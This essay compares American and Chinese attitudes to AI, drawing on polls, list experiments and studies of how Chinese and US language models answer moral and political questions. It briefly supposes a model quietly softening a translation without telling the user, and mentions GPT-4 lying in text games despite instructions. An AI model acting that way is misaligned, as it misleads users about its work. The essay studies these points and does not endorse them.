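The priorities Americans give pollsters for their government are quite unlike those in the AI Action Plan. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

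Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The Action Plan, by contrast, puts innovation and winning the race first, and Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

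The conflict is real but easy to exaggerate. Respondents could call everything important, so the poll doesn't show how many jobs they would give up to stay ahead of China. Most also thought economic growth highly important, and the White House would say its plan serves both growth and workers. Republicans, whose party wrote the plan, cared more than Democrats about growth and competition. Still, only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, just 9% of Americans said AI does more good than harm, and 47% of those aged 18 to 29 said it does more harm than good.

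On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters passed 27 measures to limit data centres or express opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The only vote that didn't favour limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

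The Action Plan, by contrast, calls for faster building and offers federal land for it. The votes are in one way better evidence than a poll, because a town that bans a data centre gives up something, such as tax revenue or construction work. But they came from a small and unusual set of places. Of the 41 measures on Bonatesta's list, 21 were in Ohio. The reasons were also mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, mentions anger over utility bills and pollution. People can use a chatbot every day and still oppose a data centre near their homes, so the votes are weak evidence of which tasks Americans want AI to do.

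### Can Chinese survey answers be taken at face value?

Chinese citizens have no comparable vote on their government's AI plans, which makes surveys more important there but also harder to trust. Criticising a policy that the country's leader has promoted is riskier in China than in the United States, so respondents may worry that officials could see their answers, or may give the answer that seems expected.

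Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold back their real views in surveys. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group might see three harmless statements, while the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can compare that with the share who say yes when asked directly.

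In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran online list experiments in China using four common questions about support for the regime. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found a similar pattern in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Over 90% of their respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. The researchers regard even those figures as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the lists either.

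List experiments need large samples to give precise answers, and respondents who count carelessly can distort the results. These experiments were also about the party, not AI. If Chinese respondents overstated their hopes for AI by 25 points, the share who expect it to save them time would fall from 78% to 53%, slightly below the average across countries. The true distortion on that question is probably much smaller, because it is hard to see why anyone would be afraid to say that a chatbot wastes their time. Fear is more likely to affect answers about whether respondents trust their own government to regulate AI. Only 31% of Americans trust theirs to do so, the lowest figure of any country in the AI Index's comparison, and it would be unwise to compare a Chinese figure with it as if people had answered equally freely in both countries.

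Online surveys can also over-represent people who are young, urban and educated, and they are unlikely to reach a pensioner in a Gansu village. Stanford HAI warns of this over-representation in a survey in which more than 80% of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work.

### Twenty models and two moral surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Chinese models give answers that reflect Chinese values, as one might expect because the companies that train them may worry about regulators. The study used ten models from each country. The American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones included models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot.

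An earlier comparison had suggested that origin matters. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models collectivist ones. But the only people in that study were 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a stand-in for Westerners. Haslett and colleagues instead used thousands of existing answers from people in both countries to two questionnaires:

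- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
- The World Values Survey has 290 questions, of which the researchers used 19. These ask whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants.

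Each model answered 20 times in each of six conditions. The questions were in English or Chinese, and the instructions said the model was Chinese, said it was American, or didn't mention nationality.

To compare a model with a person, the researchers first adjusted each set of answers so that its average was zero. This removes the effect of a general habit of giving high or low marks. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of the two sets, which is 1 if the patterns match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

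similarity = (sum of the products of matching answers) ÷ (length of the first set × length of the second)

The length of a set of answers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose there were only three questions, about divorce, casual sex and parents hitting their children. A model's adjusted answers are 1, 0 and −1, and a person's are 0, 1 and −1. The products of the paired answers are 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1. Each set has length √2, so the lengths multiply to 2, and the similarity is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

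All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the researchers measured how much this depended on a model's origin with an equation of this form:

similarity = *a* + *b*·*N* + *c*·*O* + *d*·*N*·*O*

Here *N* is the person's nationality and *O* the model's origin, each +0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. The estimate for *b* was −0.30 and for *d* 0.03. The difference in similarity between Chinese and American respondents is *b* + *d*·*O*, which gives:

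- for an American model, −0.30 − 0.015 = −0.315
- for a Chinese model, −0.30 + 0.015 = −0.285

A model's Chinese origin therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap. Origin made no detectable difference on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in this analysis.

Translating the questions or assigning a nationality had larger but still small effects. The table shows how much closer a model's answers came to a person's when each feature matched that person's nationality.

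| What matched | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Nationality assigned to the model | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country where the model was made | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Much of the gap on the World Values Survey came from a few questions. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits more justifiable. Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones. On the other questionnaire, the gap came from statements about preventing harm, which Americans and the models rated above all others, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings.

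Haslett and colleagues can't be sure why this happened, because the companies keep their training data secret. Several things could explain it without anyone in China having chosen American values. About half the text on the internet is in English, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of its models. Developers in both countries also commonly train models to be harmless, which may lead them to score highly on care.

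### How much the result can bear

The study is good evidence that a Chinese company doesn't automatically produce a model with the average Chinese person's moral opinions, but weaker evidence that the models have "American values" in general. The average similarity between a model and an individual respondent, across both nationalities, was about 0.43 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.21 on the other questionnaire, so a model typically didn't match an individual closely. Americans also disagree with each other about casual sex and abortion, and the models' answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment are closer to a liberal American's than a conservative one's.

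The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also separates the two populations poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The questionnaire is therefore a doubtful measure of what is distinctively Chinese, although the models' answers leaned towards the Americans' much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

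The estimates of −0.30 and 0.03 come from 15 models. They exclude Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE-4.5, which each declined at least one World Values Survey question in all 20 attempts. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones that may answer differently.

The study's most important limit is its choice of questions. The researchers used only 19 of the survey's 290 questions, partly because Chinese responses were missing for some of the others, including ones about security and political regimes. The study therefore compares the models mainly on private and social morality, and leaves out the subjects where the Chinese government is most likely to care how a model answers.

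### Political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, did look at politics. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, in up to six languages. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Nothing in the first request indicated that the description would be checked for opinions.

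The clearest contrast was between American models working in English and Chinese models working in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. The Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

This comparison changes both the model's origin and the language, and each had an effect. Models in general were more favourable to people with pro-China views when writing in Chinese. Averaged over languages, Chinese models were particularly critical of people whom the researchers had tagged as hostile to China.

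The paper's title somewhat overstates its evidence. Buyl and colleagues showed that models from different regions have different leanings, but not that each model reflects its creators' beliefs. An engineer at Baidu may admire a Hong Kong activist and still train a model that describes him unfavorably. The researchers also tested only four Chinese models, and those aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international users. The American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values.

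### What Chinese regulators require

Chinese companies have a legal reason to control their models' political answers. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued interim rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The rules took effect that August. Providers must uphold the *core socialist values*, an official list of 12 that includes patriotism and harmony but also freedom, equality and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

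A technical standard of February 2024 gave companies a way to test this. Under the standard, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A company therefore has to train its model on which political questions to answer and how to answer them acceptably, because a model that refused them all would fail the test.

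According to a memo described by Reuters in July 2025, the U.S. State and Commerce Departments asked models from Alibaba and DeepSeek a standard list of questions in English and Chinese. The models were more likely than American ones to agree with Beijing's positions, such as its claims in the South China Sea. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

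The testers work for a government that wants allies to buy American AI, so their choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Because their test looked for the Communist Party's narratives, it can't measure how often American models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington. But the result fits what Buyl and colleagues, who had no such interest, found with a different method, and is what one would expect from companies that follow the 2023 rules.

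### Divorce and Tiananmen

If a woman in Chengdu asks a Chinese model whether it is wrong to divorce a husband she no longer loves, it might answer much as an American model would. It might then refuse to tell her what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. These responses are compatible because different stages of the model's development can shape them.

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and developers in both countries get much of that text from the same public internet. It then learns from examples and ratings to be helpful and avoid harm, using methods that Chinese and American companies largely share. Its answer about divorce probably comes from these two stages. The company can also add political limits by removing forbidden material from the training data, training the model on approved replies, and placing a separate filter between the model and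 the user. Journalists who tried DeepSeek's app in January 2025 saw it start to answer some sensitive questions and then delete what it had written, which suggests the app used such a filter.

The rules give a company strong reasons to work on its model's answer about Tiananmen but almost none to work on the answer about divorce, because telling the woman that her happiness matters breaks no rule. Matching the average Chinese respondent wouldn't help the company either, since many of its customers are young people in cities who may not share that respondent's views.

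It also matters whether a limit is trained into the model or applied by a filter on the developer's website. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others let anyone download many of their models. A firm in Texas that runs one on its own computers avoids the website's filter but still gets whatever the model learned in training. The firm could train the model further to remove some of the political limits, but the model's answers about divorce might barely change.

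A Chinese model's replies about Taiwan mostly reflect what the government requires, while its replies about casual sex mostly reflect the text and methods developers happened to use. Neither set of replies is a good guide to what Chinese people value. American companies face no equivalent list of forbidden topics, though the federal rules against "woke AI" give companies that sell to the government a reason to adjust some political answers too.

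### From answers to conduct

A questionnaire shows how a model tends to reply when someone asks for its opinion and allows only a number. This is useful because people do ask chatbots what is right and wrong. If a model gives the same rating 20 times in a row, the rating is at least not due to chance.

But few people ask a model to rate euthanasia from 1 to 10. Buyl and colleagues point out that models answer direct questions inconsistently, that the answers depend heavily on wording, and that even the position of an option in a multiple-choice question can affect the choice. They had models describe people instead, although their measure still relies on each model to judge the tone of what it wrote. Haslett and colleagues found that adding one sentence about nationality made Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and ERNIE-4.5 answer questions they had always refused before. A model that refuses one form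 of request may therefore still help with the same subject in another.

A model's opinions also don't determine what it will do for a user. A model that rates corporal punishment as almost never justifiable might still translate a school's rules on caning faithfully, because the user asked for a translation. Another model that gives the same rating might soften the rules without telling the user. Their answers to the questionnaire would not reveal this difference. Similarly, in the text-based games, instructing GPT-4 not to lie did not make it more honest.

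The link between the values a model expresses and a country's uses of AI is weaker still. A Chinese hospital and an American one could run the same model, which gives the same answers about divorce, and use it for entirely different patients. A company that wants to know whether an AI companion built on a Chinese model will encourage a 75-year-old widower to ring his daughter would have to read its conversations, because the model's score on the World Values Survey doesn't measure that.

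## Are national values the best explanation of the differences?

The two governments' plans for AI overlap a good deal, but the countries still differ. People in China are more hopeful about AI than Americans are, Chinese officials say more about elder care, and Chinese models tend to repeat the Communist Party's positions on politics. Many writers attribute such differences to national values. They disagree about which country comes out better, so the idea is not simply patriotism on one side.

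### The case for values

Writing for the American think tank Third Way, Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, match six American values with six Chinese ones:

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Free market | Market authoritarianism |
| Rule of law, checks and balances | Rule of the state, top-down authority |
| Privacy and equal treatment | Collectivism and deference to authority |
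| Free speech and a free press | Social harmony and stability |
| Pluralism | Homogeneity |
| Beacon of democracy | Middle Kingdom |

Shen and Kessler think both governments want much the same things from AI, including growth, stability at home and influence abroad, but that different values shape how they define and pursue these goals. Their best example is personal data. They cite a 2022 survey in which only 19% of Chinese consumers were unwilling to give personal information in return for good, personalised services. In another study, 39% of Chinese respondents wanted to keep the same number of surveillance cameras in their community and 38% wanted more. In a 2015 American survey, over 90% said it was important to control who could get information about them.

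These surveys asked different questions. Americans who say control is important still give Google their data every day in return for a good service, so they might have answered the Chinese question much as Chinese consumers did. Shen and Kessler would need answers to the same question from both countries, and evidence that the attitudes came before the policies. They also report that 91% of Chinese people trusted their government in 2022, against 37% of Americans. Direct questions probably overstate trust in China. One set of list experiments found that they overstated support for the regime by 25 points, but subtracting that much from the trust figure would still leave 66%, so the difference in trust is probably real. But Chinese schools and media may have produced some of that trust, which would make it partly a result of government policy.

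Some of the Chinese entries in the table describe the government rather than the population. Market authoritarianism is a way of running an economy. Shen and Kessler write that Xi puts the survival of his regime above all other goals, but a ruler from any culture might do the same.

Lo (2026), in *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*, takes the opposite view of the two countries. Lo, a South China Morning Post columnist, credits Chinese officials and bosses with a sense of social responsibility towards workers, and thinks American technology bosses will develop AI in any direction as long as they come out ahead. He points out that the American technology industry had announced more than 123,000 job cuts by early June 2026, over 65% more than in the same period of 2025.

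To show that Confucian values make the difference, Lo would need comparable figures for China and evidence of why Chinese employers kept people on. Some Chinese employers have expected very long hours. In 2019, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, called it a blessing to work from nine to nine, six days a week, and in 2021 China's highest court reminded companies that this schedule was illegal. "Oligarchic" is also an odd name for a national value, because it describes who has power. Most Americans want their government to protect workers from AI, so if American companies don't protect them, that may be because of who makes the decisions.

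In *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (2026), Dreyer, an editor in Shanghai, connects China's optimism about AI with its written language, which began about 3,500 years ago with questions that diviners recorded on bones and turtle shells. The character 文, the root of the words for writing and culture, originally meant "interlocking patterns", and Dreyer describes Chinese civilisation as a huge mental map of such patterns. He argues that people who already see themselves as parts of a larger network adapt easily to digital ones, and that Chinese thinking "finds its ultimate realization in the neural network".

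Dreyer would need to show that people who read Chinese characters welcome AI more than otherwise similar people who don't. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Indonesians, who write in the Latin alphabet, were about as excited about AI as Chinese respondents. The script also cannot explain changes within one lifetime. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how Mao's government persecuted scientists and how schools and universities closed during the Cultural Revolution, before Deng Xiaoping put science at the centre of China's development from 1978. People used Chinese characters throughout. Dreyer could reply that the script makes people receptive only when other conditions are right, but then those conditions explain most of the change.

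Hine and Floridi (2022), whose word counts showed American policy changing with each president, also give a more scholarly version of the case for values in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*. They connect America's reliance on markets with what the sociologist Max Weber called the Protestant ethic, in which hard work shows a person's character and helps win salvation. They connect China's planning with a Confucian ideal in which the government sets out a vision of harmony and people follow it, as children follow a father.

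They apply this to surveillance, citing research which found that Chinese systems favour *recall* over *precision*. Recall is the share of wanted people whom a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who really are wanted. Suppose a city of one million contains 100 wanted people, and the police can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Wanted people flagged | Others flagged | Recall | Precision |
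|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 9,500 | 95% | 1% |
| Strict | 60 | 140 | 60% | 30% |

The sensitive setting finds 35 more wanted people but flags 9,360 more innocent ones. Someone who ranks social order far above individual rights has a reason to choose it. But so does a police chief, whatever his values, if he would lose his job over a missed suspect and never face a court over a wrongful stop.

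### Other explanations and what they predict

At least six explanations other than values could account for the differences. Each makes a different prediction about where else the same uses of AI should appear, or when those uses should change.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Values of the population | The differences survive changes of government, law and prices |
| Interests of rulers and companies | Control is tight where power or profit is at stake and loose elsewhere |
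| Ageing population | Countries short of carers promote AI for older people, whatever their traditions |
| Share of manufacturing | Countries with many factories concentrate on industrial AI |
| Access to chips and power | Each country works hardest on whatever it lacks, and stops when it no longer lacks it |
| Legal institutions | Companies avoid products that could get them sued or shut down |
| Recent growth | People are optimistic where living standards have risen quickly, and less so after growth slows |

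De Sousa Santos (2026), in *Between the USA-State Inc. and China's Party-State*, sees both countries as segments of one global capitalism. In the American segment, the state serves multinational companies, while in the Chinese one, the Communist Party directs the state, which plays the strategic role. On this account, rulers and companies choose what keeps them rich or powerful, and talk about values comes afterwards.

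The models provide some of the best evidence that interests explain the differences. Chinese and American models differ over Taiwan and Hong Kong activists but hardly at all over casual sex, even though the two populations disagree about it. Interests could also explain what Lo admires. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) reports that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses and increasingly worries about threats to political and social stability. A government can protect jobs because it fears unrest, because it cares about workers, or both, and workers may not notice the difference until protecting them no longer serves the government's interests.

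Ageing could explain China's interest in AI for elder care, but the explanation has to rely on future ageing, because about 18% of Americans were 65 or older in 2024, compared with about 16% of people in China. The United Nations expects the share to reach roughly 30% in China and 23% in the United States by 2050. Decades of the one-child policy have also left many Chinese parents with only one child to look after them, and rural pensions are very small.

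Confucian values could lead a government to promote AI that helps people care for their parents, or to resist machines that relieve them of that duty. Because these values fit either policy, they don't explain why China chose one of them.

Factories account for about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's. In 2024, Chinese factories installed around 295,000 industrial robots, more than half of the world's total. A factory owner who already has robots has more use for AI that controls them, so China would probably have more industrial AI even if the two populations had identical values. Germany also has a large manufacturing sector, and its government began promoting digital factories in the early 2010s through a programme called Industrie 4.0. Chinese planners borrowed from that programme for Made in China 2025, their 2015 industrial plan. Germany's traditions are Christian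 and liberal rather than Confucian, so the two countries' shared interest in digital factories probably comes from their large manufacturing sectors.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Since 2020, however, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, ten times as much as the United States. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, say that America has the best chips and models but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. The essay appeared in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) ("Former Google CEO and Stanford scholars write jointly").

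This helps explain, without any difference in values, why the AI Action Plan devotes so much space to data centres and the electricity grid. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that the country's approach is commonly described as "frugal innovation" or "self-reliance". Those descriptions also fit this explanation, because a company with too few chips has to be frugal. But the shortage is partly China's own choice, since Beijing restricts imports of chips from the American company Nvidia to make Chinese companies buy domestic ones. Beijing accepts slower progress in order to become independent, which could reflect its values or just its expectation that Washington will cut off supplies again.

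Legal institutions are another possible explanation. Dan Wang calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". American entrepreneurs trust the courts to protect their inventions and wealth, while Chinese entrepreneurs remember the crackdown that began in 2020, which by Shen and Kessler's account wiped $1.1 trillion from the value of China's big technology companies. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) argues that open societies are at a disadvantage. He and Wang both explain what countries do with AI by how people make decisions there, rather than by what they think makes life worth living. But laws can also express values. Americans wrote the First Amendment because they cared about speech and religion, and it still binds legislators and officials who might care less.

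Bequelin traces China's confidence in progress to its experience of rapid growth. By his figures, output per person grew nearly fiftyfold in four decades, and China built 40,000 km of high-speed railway in under 16 years. There are good reasons for someone who grew up without a telephone and now pays for vegetables with one to expect the next technology to help too, and for Americans whose towns lost their factories over the same period to doubt it.

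Recent growth explains China's optimism better than the script does, but not perfectly. India and Indonesia have also grown quickly, yet their young people were about as likely as young Americans to call the dangers of AI very serious. China's economy may soon provide a better test. Dan Wang describes it as limp, with high unemployment and weak consumption. If optimism depends on recent growth, it should fall over the next few years, starting with young people who can't find work.

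### A country is not one mind

All these contrasts treat China and America as if each were one person with one set of beliefs. In an earlier essay, *After The AI Revolution*, Dreyer admits that the metaphor of a single social body is hard to resist when writing about China. He uses it himself when he says that American genius explores the frontiers of knowledge while Chinese genius often serves a larger social goal. He also writes that few people in the Trump administration, Silicon Valley or China's planning apparatus stop to ask what a flourishing life is. If so, ideas about flourishing can't be guiding their decisions very closely.

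American companies can make opposite choices within days of each other. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, its rival OpenAI quickly stepped in, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Both companies are in San Francisco, so "American values" cannot explain why they chose differently.

*Human Rights and Asian Values*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1997), makes the classic version of this objection. In the 1990s, Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, and other leaders argued that Asians care more about order and discipline than about freedom. Sen replied that about 60% of the world's people live in Asia and that no values set them all apart from everyone else. Even within China, there are Buddhist as well as Confucian traditions, and Buddhists attach great importance to freedom.

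Sen also thought that the leaders had misread Confucius. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." When a governor praised a man for reporting his own father's theft of a sheep, Confucius replied that honest people in his village behaved differently, with fathers covering up for sons and sons for fathers. Loyalty to family can therefore conflict with obedience to the state. A Confucian daughter might refuse to give the police her father's conversations with a companion chatbot, although writers who use "Confucian" to mean obedient would expect her to cooperate.

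Sen separates the belief that freedom matters from the belief that *everyone* should have it. Aristotle held the first belief but excluded women and slaves, and several Indian thinkers valued freedom only for the upper classes. Few people anywhere held both beliefs until recently, so Sen rejects the claim that modern liberty is an ancient Western idea that Asia lacks.

A defender of national values can accept all this and reply that averages can still differ. Men are taller than women on average, though many women are taller than many men. Sen himself says it would not be strange for Asian countries to share some feature, such as more support for elderly parents. In Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, he also accepts that deep comparisons based on real history could be very interesting. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights*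 (1996) suggests that cultures that disagree about rights often accept the same ones but rank them differently.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. For individualism, only 16.6% of the variation was between countries.

Even a 16.6% share of the variance in individualism leaves room for noticeable differences between countries. If the total variance is 1 and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is √0.166, or about 0.41, between countries and √0.834, or about 0.91, within them. If one country is one standard deviation above the average country and another is one below, their averages differ by 0.81, or 0.89 of the standard deviation within each country. A person picked at random from the more individualist country would then score higher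 than a person picked at random from the other about 74% of the time. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what a particular widower wants from a companion chatbot, but a company that sells the same chatbot to ten million people could sensibly adjust it to the national average.

Sen is right that national averages don't justify denying anyone's freedom, but averages can affect what people build and sell, as his critics say. It is still unclear where the averages come from. *Culture as a Consequence* (Taras and Steel, 2010) argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that values are effects as well as causes. Germany provides some evidence that they are. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after reunification, people from the formerly communist east still wanted the state to do more for them than westerners did. East and West Germans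 had shared a language and a state before 1945, so decades under different governments had probably changed their values.

### Testing the explanations

If a country reverses its policy while its population stays the same, national values alone can't explain the change. Shen and Kessler open their report with Biden's executive order on AI, which they say reflects "values recognizable to all Americans". Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, six months after their report appeared. He had won the popular vote by about 1.5 percentage points, so a small movement among voters produced a large change in policy. National values might still explain what successive presidents kept, such as their reliance on private companies, but the companies' lobbying might explain it too.

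China has also reversed course, without changing its leader. Xi's government began cracking down on technology companies in 2020. In February 2025, Xi invited their founders, including Jack Ma, to a meeting where he encouraged private business. Neither Chinese tradition nor Xi's background had changed in that time. Growth had slowed, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, so the government needed the companies more. This supports the explanation based on rulers' interests.

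Comparing China with its neighbours tests whether a shared heritage leads to similar uses of AI:

- **Taiwan** shares written Chinese and a Confucian heritage with the mainland, but it is a democracy with a free press. Its legislature passed a basic law on AI in December 2025 that includes privacy and human autonomy among its principles. The government also paid for a Taiwanese language model, TAIDE, partly because it did not want people to depend on models with Beijing's political views.
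- **Singapore** has an ethnic Chinese majority, courts on the British model and a party that has governed since 1959. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics*, describes it as a blend of "East" and "West". Its government can order people to correct online statements that it considers false, but its national language-model programme builds on both American and Chinese models.
- **Japan** uses Chinese characters alongside its own scripts, and about 29% of its people are 65 or older. Its government has supported care robots for more than a decade. Its AI law of May 2025 contains no fines and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation.

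Taiwan is the most informative case because it shares Chinese writing and Confucian ethics with China, yet its rules on speech are much closer to America's. This suggests that neither leads naturally to political control of AI. Singapore fits the idea that a long-ruling party likes to supervise what people say, but its heritage could also be a cause. Japan's care robots fit the ageing explanation, but Japan also has Confucian traditions, so values could also explain them.

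In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging began giving isolated older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that suggests activities and keeps them company. The state has used AI roughly as China's State Council hopes it will be used, although New York is neither Confucian nor communist. Loneliness and a shortage of carers can therefore lead to similar uses of AI in quite different political systems. The programme started with only about 800 people, so it doesn't show that Americans want such robots as much as Chinese people do.

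Comparing one company's products in different countries helps separate the staff's values from the conditions they work under. ByteDance, which is based in Beijing, runs Douyin in mainland China and has run its sister app, TikTok, abroad. Since 2021, Douyin has limited children under 14 to 40 minutes a day. TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit for under-18s in 2023, but most teenagers could get past it by entering a passcode. Because the same company set both limits, its founders' ideas about childhood can't explain much of the gap. Chinese regulators were demanding limits on children's time online, while American courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media because of the First Amendment. Many American parents would probably like Douyin's limit, which suggests legal institutions matter more in this case than what parents value.

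Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users by 2016, and the company wondered whether a similar bot would be as popular in a very different culture. It released one called Tay in the United States that March and withdrew it within a day, after users taught it to post racist abuse. The contrast may reflect differences between the two cultures, but a small group of hostile users was enough to ruin Tay, and platforms in China censor abuse more heavily. XiaoIce also got into trouble in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent removed it from its messaging service after it reportedly told users that its "China dream" was to go to America.

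Governments that buy AI can also combine products from the two countries. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that American companies treat intelligence as an ability to extend, while Chinese planners treat it as a way to coordinate society. But he also reports that Vietnam uses Chinese-built sensors in its cities and American language models in its public services. Vietnamese officials apparently saw no need to adopt either country's whole philosophy in order to use its products. A more thorough test would compare one companion chatbot in Shanghai, Taipei, Singapore and San Francisco, and record what its maker changed in response to laws, sales or user complaints.

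### What the idea does in politics

If Americans think that China's AI carries hostile values, slowing down looks like surrender. Shen and Kessler ask which country each value helps to "win", and warn that China could move closer to global leadership every day that America doesn't lead. This thinking can justify useful policies, such as letting scientists immigrate, which they strongly support, but it can also make any caution seem disloyal. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Trump used "American values" more as a way to attack China than as a coherent policy. The phrase suits that purpose because it is so vague that nobody has to say which American policies fall short of it.

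Writers in China can also use cultural difference defensively. The editors who introduced the Chinese version of the *Foreign Affairs* essay told readers that calling China an empire shows clear Western ideological bias. They have a point, since the essay applies the word to a country that strongly rejects it. But the warning also lets readers dismiss the essay's more practical claims, such as those about Chinese debt, without checking them.

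A government can go further and use values to excuse repression. At a human rights conference in 1993, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* warns that people can now defend harmful uses of AI in the same way, by claiming that the local culture welcomes state intervention or doesn't value privacy. Chinese authorities have used AI to profile Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and Hine and Floridi point out that the authorities have also detained many of them. The Uyghurs are Chinese citizens, so an appeal to what Chinese people value leaves out the people who suffer from the policy. Sen made this point about Asia generally, arguing that resisting the West doesn't justify taking rights away from people who are themselves Asian.

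Some differences, however, reflect sincerely held values. Some Chinese people want more cameras for safer streets, and some Americans would accept more crime in return for fewer cameras. If a companion chatbot detects that a widower may be suicidal, China's rules require the provider to alert his emergency contact. Many Americans would think this right, while others would call it a betrayal of a private conversation. Someone who blames the whole dispute on dictators or greedy companies avoids answering either side's argument. Similarly, someone who opposes Beijing's censorship still has to decide whether a model should repeat a false rumour during an epidemic.

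### How much values explain

Values explain some preferences well, especially when researchers ask what people would ideally want. Chinese participants' liking for AI with feelings is hard to explain by chip controls or manufacturing's share of the economy, although the study that found it was small. Values also explain many disputes within each country. Americans who disagree about whether AI should serve religious communities live under the same federal laws and buy chips from the same companies, so differing values are a natural explanation.

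National values explain other differences poorly. China uses AI in industry because it has so many factories, and its developers build models that need less computing power largely because they are short of chips. Chinese models answer political questions as they do because of the Party's rules, and Taiwan shows that a population with much the same heritage can do without those rules. China's optimism about AI probably owes more to four decades of economic growth than to its writing or to Confucius.

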